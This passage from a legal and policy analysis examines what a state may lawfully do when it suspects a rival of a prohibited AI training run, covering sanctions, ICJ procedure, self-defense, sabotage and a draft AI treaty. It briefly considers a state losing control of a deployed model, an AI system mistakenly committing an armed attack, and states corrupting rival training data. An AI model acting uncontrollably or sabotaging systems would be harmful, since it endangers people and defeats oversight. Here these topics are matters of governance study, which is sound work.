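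On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (Mishra, 2025). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). Each needed nine votes in favour, so no Western government had to use its veto. The sanctions returned when the deadline passed at 8 p.m. in New York on September 27. They included an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, asset freezes and travel bans (RFE/RL, 2025, *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails*).

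Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned. Sedehi sets out their three arguments:

- The European governments did not try in good faith to settle the dispute. Iran had signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA on September 9.
- They skipped steps in the JCPOA, which required a complaint to go through a joint commission and could involve foreign ministers and an advisory board before it reached the Council.
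- They had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, so they could not rely on it.

The argument about skipped steps is the strongest, because the JCPOA is an annex to resolution 2231. The European governments had made the same complaint against Iran when it began to reduce its commitments. They had started the dispute process in 2020, but the joint commission never met to consider the matter. But paragraph 11 itself mentions only a notification and a 30-day period. This wording and the UN Secretariat's decision to treat the sanctions as restored give the Europeans the better case, though not a certain one, and no court has ruled on it.

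In June 2026, the permanent members were still arguing about whether the sanctions existed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they have made them harder to enforce. The sanctions committee works by consensus, so either country can stop it from listing new people or dealing with violations. On September 17, 2026, they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, although 11 members supported the renewal. The panel had never begun work because the Council had not approved its members, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

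The snapback has not produced better information about Iran's programme either. Iran moved to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA after the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. It has also kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in June 2025. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, but ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes.

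### Speed, reach and the veto

The Council can act quickly when its members agree, as it did after the Madrid bombings, and it does not have to prove a breach first. Its decisions also bind states that never joined the relevant treaty. A country outside an AI treaty would not violate it by starting a training run above the treaty's limit, but the Council could still order that country to stop.

These advantages disappear when a permanent member objects. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto measures against themselves, their allies or their companies. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council only recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it makes decisions under Chapter VII. So an accused permanent member can vote on its own case, and so can an accuser, as Britain and the United States did over Lockerbie.

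The veto makes enforcement selective. Libya and Iran faced sanctions, but a permanent member can block sanctions against itself even when the evidence is overwhelming. Defenders of the veto reply that it keeps the Council from ordering measures that could lead to war between major powers. That concern is serious, but the veto also leaves the Council least able to act against the countries most capable of training very powerful models.

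The Council would be more useful against a smaller state, or a company operating in one, if Washington and Beijing both considered the project dangerous. A snapback could in theory make action against the two powers possible, but both would have to accept it in advance. The Council would also have to agree on the sanctions beforehand, because the Iranian mechanism only restored measures that the Council had adopted between 2006 and 2010.

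## How would these rules apply to a suspected AI training run?

Suppose two states, A and B, have joined a treaty that bans AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty lets the ICJ decide disputes, but it gives neither state a right to inspect the other's buildings and has no special rules for emergencies. A learns that companies in B bought about 10,000 AI chips, but it cannot trace where the chips went. Satellite images show cooling towers beside a small building in B, and a source at the local power company reports a steady load of about 10 megawatts there. A accuses B of hiding a prohibited training run. B denies it and refuses to let anyone in.

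### How much time does A have?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures computing capacity in H100s, each with a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. At half that speed, 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 23,000 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips would need 23 days, and 10,000 would need 2.3 days. At the full rated speed, these times would halve.

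Legal procedures usually take longer. For court cases, the table below counts the days from the request to the interim order. The last column shows how many chips could reach the limit in that time.

| Legal step | Days | Chips that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (ICJ, 1999) | 1 | 23,000 |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (ICJ, 2022) | 18 | 1,300 |
| *South Africa v. Israel* (ICJ, 2024) | 28 | 830 |
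| Southern bluefin tuna (ITLOS, 1999) | 28 | 830 |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (ICJ, 2020) | 73 | 320 |
| Normal notice before suspending a treaty | About 90 | 260 |

Only the *LaGrand* order came quickly enough to catch a run on 10,000 chips. Germany filed its case at 7.30 p.m. on March 2, 1999, and the Court's vice-president met both governments at nine the next morning. According to the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (1999), the judges issued the order that day without a hearing, despite American objections. For the first time, they used the Court's power to act on its own initiative.

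A could hardly count on getting an order as quickly. Arizona had scheduled the execution for that afternoon, so it was clear what would happen without an order. The facts were also public in the Ukraine case, when the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations (International Court of Justice, *The Court indicates provisional measures*, 2022). B denies that there is anything to stop, so the judges would probably want to hear its answer before ruling.

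A smaller cluster would leave more time, but A would be less likely to find it. A site with 1,000 chips would take 23 days to reach the limit and could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

Time is short partly because the limit is low. A run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 10,000 chips about 230 days. If A mainly fears a run of that size, even a slow court could interrupt it. An order could still be useful after B had passed the limit, by requiring B to stop training and keep the logs. It would be much less useful once B had finished the model and copied it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that detection at that stage gives "information, not a warning".

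### What A's evidence shows

A has good evidence that the building is a data center. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The missing chips make it likely that the building is used for AI.

None of this shows what the chips are computing. They may be running existing models or training one that stays below the limit. Daley points out that the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. These mixed uses also make B's refusal to admit inspectors hard to interpret. Even an innocent government has reason to refuse, because checking the work on the chips could show A how quickly B can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks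 are.

Low electricity use from the grid would not clear B of suspicion either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A government could therefore power even a very large site without connecting it to the grid.

### What A may do

The table shows A's position on this evidence. "Wrong" means that B was not carrying out a prohibited run.

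| Rule | Can A rely on it now? | Evidence A lacks | What A may do | What A owes if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly acts that break no obligation | Yes | None | Protest, or stop chip sales it never promised | Nothing |
| ICJ provisional measures | Probably | Signs of training, not just of chips | Ask for a pause and for B to preserve its logs | Probably nothing |
| Precaution and due diligence | Only to ask B to investigate | Proof that the run exists | Share its evidence and request an explanation | Nothing |
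| Countermeasures | Only if B has already broken the treaty | What the chips computed, and when | Demand compliance; freeze assets only at its own risk | An end to the measures, and compensation |
| Suspension for material breach | It can start the procedure | The same | Give notice, normally three months ahead | Reparation if it has stopped performing |
| Plea of necessity | Probably not | A grave and imminent danger with no lawful alternative | Nothing yet that would otherwise be unlawful | Reparation for the broken obligation |
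| Security Council | Yes, but it needs nine votes and no veto | Whatever would persuade the members | Ask for a pause, inspections or sanctions | Probably nothing |
| Self-defense | No | Signs of an armed attack | Prepare its defenses, but not strike | Reparation for an unlawful use of force |
| Cyber sabotage below the level of force | Disputed | What the chips are computing | Depends on the method and its effects | Reparation if the operation was unlawful |

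Timing is a particular problem for countermeasures. B could argue that it doesn't break a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP until the total passes that number. A could answer that a run planned to exceed the limit breaks the treaty from the first step. The ICJ's judgment on the Danube dams favours B, since it distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing one. If B is right, A could have perfect evidence of a run on 1,000 chips and still have to wait 23 days before taking any countermeasure, by which time the model might be finished. A duty to report runs in advance, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would largely solve this problem, because B would break the treaty by starting a run without reporting it.

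Provisional measures are better suited to those 23 days, because they can prevent a violation that has not yet happened. The main doubt is whether A's evidence shows a real and imminent risk. B would find it awkward to oppose a narrow order not to carry out a prohibited run, because if its denial is true, the order takes nothing away from it. But A would not learn from that order what was happening in the building, so it should also ask the Court to make B preserve its logs and report back. A could also ask the Court to send experts, as it did in the Corfu Channel case, although they could enter only if B let them in.

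Precaution would help A very little, because it addresses doubt about whether an activity is dangerous, and the doubt here is about whether the run exists. The treaty already bans runs of this size as too dangerous, so A has to prove only that B is carrying one out.

Suppose A's analysts put the chance of a prohibited run at 40 percent. If they then conclude that the model could kill a million people rather than a thousand, A has a stronger reason to investigate, but the chance that the run exists is still 40 percent. Precaution would be more useful if B admitted the run and claimed it fell under an exception for safe research.

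The cluster might also belong to a company that has hidden it from B's government. In that case, A's best first step may be to share its evidence. B could then no longer claim ignorance, and it would be careless not to investigate. But a guilty government, or an official helping the company, would learn what A knows and could move the chips.

A plea of necessity could at most excuse A for withholding chips it had promised to supply, and A does not yet have the evidence to support that plea. The Security Council could act on the evidence A has now, but only if no permanent member vetoed the action.

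### Could training be an armed attack?

Those who would allow force point to the scale of the danger. *Article XII*, in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and suggests that self-defense may require pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and could develop so fast. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that powerful states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, because they could not trust the rival's promises.

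A lawyer for A could combine these arguments with the last-window reading of imminence. B can copy a finished model to places A will never find, and the model may help B defend itself against any later strike. A's last chance to act might therefore come during training, long before B attacks anyone. If the possible result is the death of everyone in A, waiting for clearer evidence could defeat the purpose of self-defense.

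The case against self-defense starts with the definition of an armed attack. The ICJ reserves the term for the gravest uses of force, and even supplying weapons to rebels does not qualify. Training is computation inside B's own borders. Like a weapons factory or a nuclear reactor, it may produce something that B later uses in an attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981.

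Exceeding the treaty limit is also poor evidence of an attack. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. B's run might be more dangerous than those, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years of such progress, a run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that once needed 27 times as much computation. But A would still have to show what this model could do and that B meant to attack with it.

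A may instead fear that B, despite having no hostile plan, will lose control of the model. That danger could be just as serious but is harder to fit into Article 51. Some lawyers think that an armed attack does not require intent, so an AI system that B had deployed might conceivably commit one on B's behalf by mistake. The risk of a catastrophic accident is different, since states do not normally treat a neighbour's unsafe reactor as an armed attack, even if a meltdown could kill many people.

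The case against is much stronger under present law. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The answer might change if A had good evidence that B had decided to use a nearly finished model in an attack, for example to disable A's nuclear forces, and that only force could stop it. A's satellite images and purchase records are far weaker evidence than that.

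If A bombed the building anyway, it would probably start a war. According to Just Security, Iran began an international armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when it bombarded them and hit data centers there.

### May A sabotage the project instead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that a state will disable a rival's AI project if it fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

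They describe an escalation from spying to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Covert sabotage would be hard to notice because training often goes wrong by itself, so B might blame a failed run on a software bug.

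In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is less sure that this deterrence will work. He breaks the prediction into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is then about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step seems more likely than not.

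Delaney's doubts include the lack of a clear line between acceptable AI work and an intolerable project. A state could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to respond. A treaty limit would provide a clear line, but A would still need to know whether B had crossed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. It suggests that the United States could make such a war less likely by persuading its rivals that it would not use its lead against them.

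MAIM is mainly a theory of what states will do, and predicting that they will sabotage each other doesn't make the sabotage lawful. Its supporters also hope that the threat of attack will push rivals to accept inspections. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force, so A could not lawfully demand entry by threatening to bomb the building.

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, but it protects sovereignty. The Corfu Channel judgment would count against A if its agents physically broke in. The law on remote intrusion is less settled. Britain has said no separate rule on sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention, while France says unauthorised entry into its systems can violate its sovereignty. A Lawfare article argues that the existing legal tests miss the harm of foreign access to AI training infrastructure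 because they focus on damaging effects or coercion.

Gary Corn and Jensen examine the next step, in which a state corrupts a rival's training data. They think this would probably not be a use of force, and they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They see the main obstacle as the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another state in matters that the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether corrupting the data would be coercive depends on what the operation was meant to achieve. They stress that they are describing what the law may allow, not recommending such operations.

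More destructive operations are harder to justify. The Stuxnet computer worm physically damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, and many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has formally said so. If A hacked the cooling system and the building burned down, that would look much more like bombing the building than like spoiling data.

The Lieber Institute analysis assumes that no treaty bans the training. If one did, and B really was violating it, B could no longer claim that large training runs were purely its own affair, which would weaken any objection that A had intervened unlawfully. The violation might also justify sabotage as a countermeasure, a ground that Gary Corn and Jensen consider mostly unavailable against ordinary AI research.

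But covert sabotage makes a poor countermeasure. A has to demand compliance first, and the measure must aim to make B comply. If B thinks a software bug ruined its run, it will fix the bug and start again. A should also choose a reversible method where it can. Interrupting a run for a week might qualify, while deleting the only copy of a model would be much harder to justify.

If the suspicion was wrong, A would lose both advantages. It might have corrupted a hospital's records or a bank's fraud detection software, and it would owe compensation if the operation was unlawful. But B would first have to prove that A was responsible, which could be as difficult as proving what was inside the building.

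## Could an AI treaty set its own rules for acting on suspicion?

In the hypothetical case, A could not enter the suspicious building in B and had to rely on general rules of international law. States drafting an AI treaty could replace many of those rules with their own. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility do not apply where states have agreed special rules on the same point, and the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to have its own clauses on breach. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have agreed not to retaliate on their own judgment when they suspect a trade violation. They must first obtain a ruling and the organisation's permission.

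An AI treaty could instead let parties do more on weaker evidence. The parties could accept surprise inspections, for example, or agree that an accused party must prove its innocence. But they can't set aside a peremptory norm or impose duties on countries that haven't joined.

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation and do not specify a response. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues specifies responses in Articles X to XII, which cover inspections, disputes and "Protective Actions" that can include military strikes. The clauses are a first attempt. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version presented by If Anyone Builds It, the drafters call the treaty an illustrative example and admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

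### Who can stop an inspection

Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The request goes to an Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China. If the Council approves, the host must give inspectors access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

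Article XI lets a worried party ask for an explanation. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can help resolve it. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

These deadlines are short for a treaty, but the Council has no deadline for its own decisions. If the accuser waits five days for an explanation and the Council then approves an inspection at once, inspectors would enter on about the sixth day. By then, roughly 3,900 chips running at half their rated speed could have reached the limit. The accuser could also request the inspection immediately, without first asking for an explanation.

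The drafters borrowed challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main rules are in its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and the timetable is in an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| | AI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | 5 days | 10 days |
| Votes on an inspection | Every Council member must approve | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours |
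| Does the suspect have a vote? | Yes, if it sits on the Council | No, and neither does the accuser |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country |
| Who chooses the inspectors | Both the accuser and the suspect must approve them | The organisation's Director-General, who may not send nationals of either state |
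| Searches at the exit | People and vehicles | Vehicles, but not people or their private cars |
| Annual limit | 20 inspections in each party's territory | None |

Suppose the United States wants to inspect a building in China. Under the AI draft, China could use its seat on the Council to block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a Council of 41 members, China would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection. They could do so only if they considered the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so the same evidence would almost certainly lead to an inspection.

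Scher and colleagues want the Council's voting rules to reflect the power of the United States and China, whose participation they consider essential. They also expect a small Council to be more flexible. The veto matters less at declared data centers, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring. It is most harmful at undeclared sites, where a government would probably hide a prohibited run. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies a similar problem in nuclear treaties, where states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI governance include safeguards against this.

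If the Council's only members were the United States and China, barring the accuser and the suspect from voting would leave nobody to approve an inspection when one accused the other. Inspections could still happen if the rule were that they go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them. The limit of 20 inspections a year would then be the main protection against harassment.

Governments may not use even a good voting rule. No party has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty. Governments have asked for less formal missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France did not request a challenge inspection before they bombed Syria in April 2018, a week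 after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one instead of bombing.

Short deadlines also depend on administrative preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had not designated points of entry for inspectors, according to the OPCW. A 24-hour deadline in an AI treaty would have little effect if inspectors still had to wait for visas.

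### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of the draft applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Any party may then take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force.

The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting state may not use it as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

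Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to state the power openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences of cheating. Stating it also lets them add limits against misuse. MIRI, the drafters' institute, argues in its *Summary* (2026) that governments frightened of superintelligence may use force whatever a treaty provides, and presents inspections and dispute settlement as ways to avoid war.

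The argument about limits is good, but the limits in the text are weak. Article II defines 20 terms but not "credible evidence", which might mean proof that would convince a court or the word of one informant whom an intelligence agency believes. The informant behind the American claim about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories seemed credible to many officials at the time. The public statement also doesn't have to include any evidence.

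The last-resort rule has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a large cluster could finish a prohibited run within days, a government could call almost any suspected run time-sensitive and skip sanctions and diplomacy. The draft also treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so credible evidence of a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could trigger Article XII. The acting state would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

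No one has to approve a Protective Action in advance. Afterwards, the Council can condemn it only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. An earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, but the later draft drops this requirement.

Under Articles X and XII, if the United States suspected a site in China, it would need China's agreement to inspect the site but not to bomb it. A government that couldn't get inspectors in would have a reason to consider force earlier.

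Article XII would also change who pays for a mistake. It requires only credible evidence of a violation, whereas the rules on countermeasures require an actual violation. If a party investigated carefully and in good faith but bombed a weather-forecasting center by mistake, it could argue that it had complied with the agreement and owed nothing. Other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's requirements, and the draft does not provide compensation if the suspected violation turns out not to have happened.

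### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, for example to help fight rebels. Because it has consented, the troops do not violate the ban on force. Article XII could be read as the same kind of consent, given years earlier by treaty.

There are precedents for a treaty setting its own rules on intervention. The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembly of member states decides to do so (Article 4(h)). The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, but the Burundian government objected and African leaders decided not to send them without its consent.

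Cyprus is a more troubling example. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, it accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order if they could not act together. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Cyprus maintains that "action" never included force. The clause allowed action only to restore the previous order, yet Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. Article XII's ban on conquest and regime change could fail in the same way if nobody could enforce it.

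Supporters of advance consent argue that a state that can invite troops now should also be able to agree now to admit them later. A promise might also be more useful if the state can't withdraw it after it starts to cheat. Opponents reply that consent has to exist when the force is used. In the case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the ICJ held that the Congolese government could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without formalities. That consent was largely informal, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a state can withdraw consent it gave by treaty. But it is hard to describe a government as consenting if it objects while its data center is under attack.

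If the consent is valid, Article XII need not conflict with the UN Charter. If the consent is invalid, Article 103 of the Charter gives the ban on force priority over the AI treaty. The parties can't avoid this by declaring that AI training triggers self-defense, because a few states cannot change Article 51 for everyone else.

A conflict with a peremptory norm would have worse consequences. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. The International Law Commission gave the example of a treaty providing for an unlawful use of force. The Convention does not let the parties remove the conflicting clause and keep the rest, so the limits on training would be void as well. For a treaty between the United States and China, this would depend on customary law. The parties could also argue, as with the plea of necessity, that a small strike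 is not serious enough to count as aggression.

Judges would probably try to uphold the treaty by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. The article would then add little to a state's right of self-defense, and a suspected training run alone would still not justify a strike. Drafters who want the treaty upheld should write that restriction into the text rather than rely on a court to infer it.

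### Countries that never joined, or have left

Scher and colleagues want Article XII to apply to countries outside the agreement too. But a treaty can't bind a country that has not accepted it, or take away that country's protection under the Charter. An outsider that trained a huge model would not be violating the treaty, and the parties could not gain the right to bomb it by agreeing among themselves.

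The draft has a withdrawal clause like the INF Treaty's, but it requires 12 months' notice instead of six. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons also required six months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Under the AI draft, the departing state must use the 12 months to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This duty is legally sound because the state is still a party during that time. If it refused, it would be in breach of the treaty, and the other parties could respond with countermeasures.

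The draft also keeps a state subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. States can agree that some duties will outlast their membership, but it is much more doubtful that a state's consent to military force continues after it leaves, especially since the draft describes such a state as a non-party. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when it had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under authority that does not depend on membership of that treaty, and it did not authorise military force.

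This precedent supports a different approach, in which the United States and China could ask the Council to require all UN members to respect the limit on training, and to agree in advance on sanctions for a country that refuses. That would lawfully bind countries outside the treaty. It would not solve enforcement against the United States or China unless both also gave up the chance to veto action against themselves, as a snapback would require.

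### Milder clauses

A treaty can shift the burden of proof without authorising force. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes some way towards this. A party under inspection must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, and if it gives inspectors less than full access, it must try to answer their concern by other means. These rules require the suspected party to produce evidence, but they do not settle who loses if doubt remains.

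Article VII of the AI draft sets such a rule for declared data centers. If the agreement's technical body can't be sufficiently confident that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation. The technical body can also pause a reported training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

The parties could extend this automatic pause to suspected sites, so the computers stop when an inspection request arrives and stay off until the inspectors have finished. Pausing a site by mistake would be fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $210,000 worth of hardware, not counting lost business. Some sites, such as one that runs a hospital's systems, would need an exception. An owner could ignore the pause,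 but other parties could prove that violation much more easily than the training itself.

An innocent state needs a realistic way to clear itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a register of what their chips have done, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. An H100 running at half its rated speed would need about 560,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 chips produces 2.4 million chip-hours in ten days, so its owner would have to account for at least 77 percent of them. Over a hundred days, the share rises to about 98 percent, because 560,000 unexplained chip-hours would still be enough for one prohibited run. Inspectors who assumed that the chips ran faster would need a more complete record.

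Checking the register is difficult. One method is to rerun samples of the declared work, but this requires a data center that both sides trust with their secrets. A duty to explain would therefore work much better if the parties had built one before anyone was accused.

Copying the chemical weapons rules too closely would cause a different problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. Inspectors can still take samples in a chemical plant, but under the same rules they may learn almost nothing in a data center. An AI treaty would have to give inspectors some access to the logs or the chips.

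If a government refuses all access, the treaty could direct decision-makers to infer that it is hiding a violation, which would remove much of the benefit of secrecy. But states also have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and many governments inferred that it still had banned weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A fair clause would first let the host offer another way to answer the suspicion. A refusal should then carry only reversible consequences, such as a halt to chip deliveries, and should not be a ground for force.

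Innocent sites should also be able to recover their losses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Council consider charging the accuser for the inspection itself if the request was abusive. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would allow penalties for frivolous or abusive requests, including temporary loss of the right to request inspections (CTBTO, 2023).

Making accusers pay for every false alarm would probably be a mistake. No government has used its right to demand a chemical weapons inspection in almost 30 years, even though it wouldn't have to pay for an honest mistake. All parties could instead pay into a fund that compensates innocent sites, and the fund could recover the money from accusers who acted in bad faith. Compensation of $210,000 a day for a large site would be affordable.

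The AI draft leaves disputes to the Council and has no clause giving a court jurisdiction. The parties could agree in advance that a small standing panel may issue provisional measures within, say, 48 hours. Such speed is plausible because, in commercial arbitration, an emergency arbitrator under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules normally decides within five days.

The panel's powers could be limited to pausing a run, preserving logs and admitting inspectors. The panel could require plausible evidence of a violation to pause a run for a few days, and stronger evidence to extend the pause, much as the European judges in Kadi's case expected the justification for freezing his assets to get stronger over time. The United States and China might still refuse to let outside judges stop their computers even for a week. But they would give up less than under Article XII, which would let any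 other party decide alone to bomb them.
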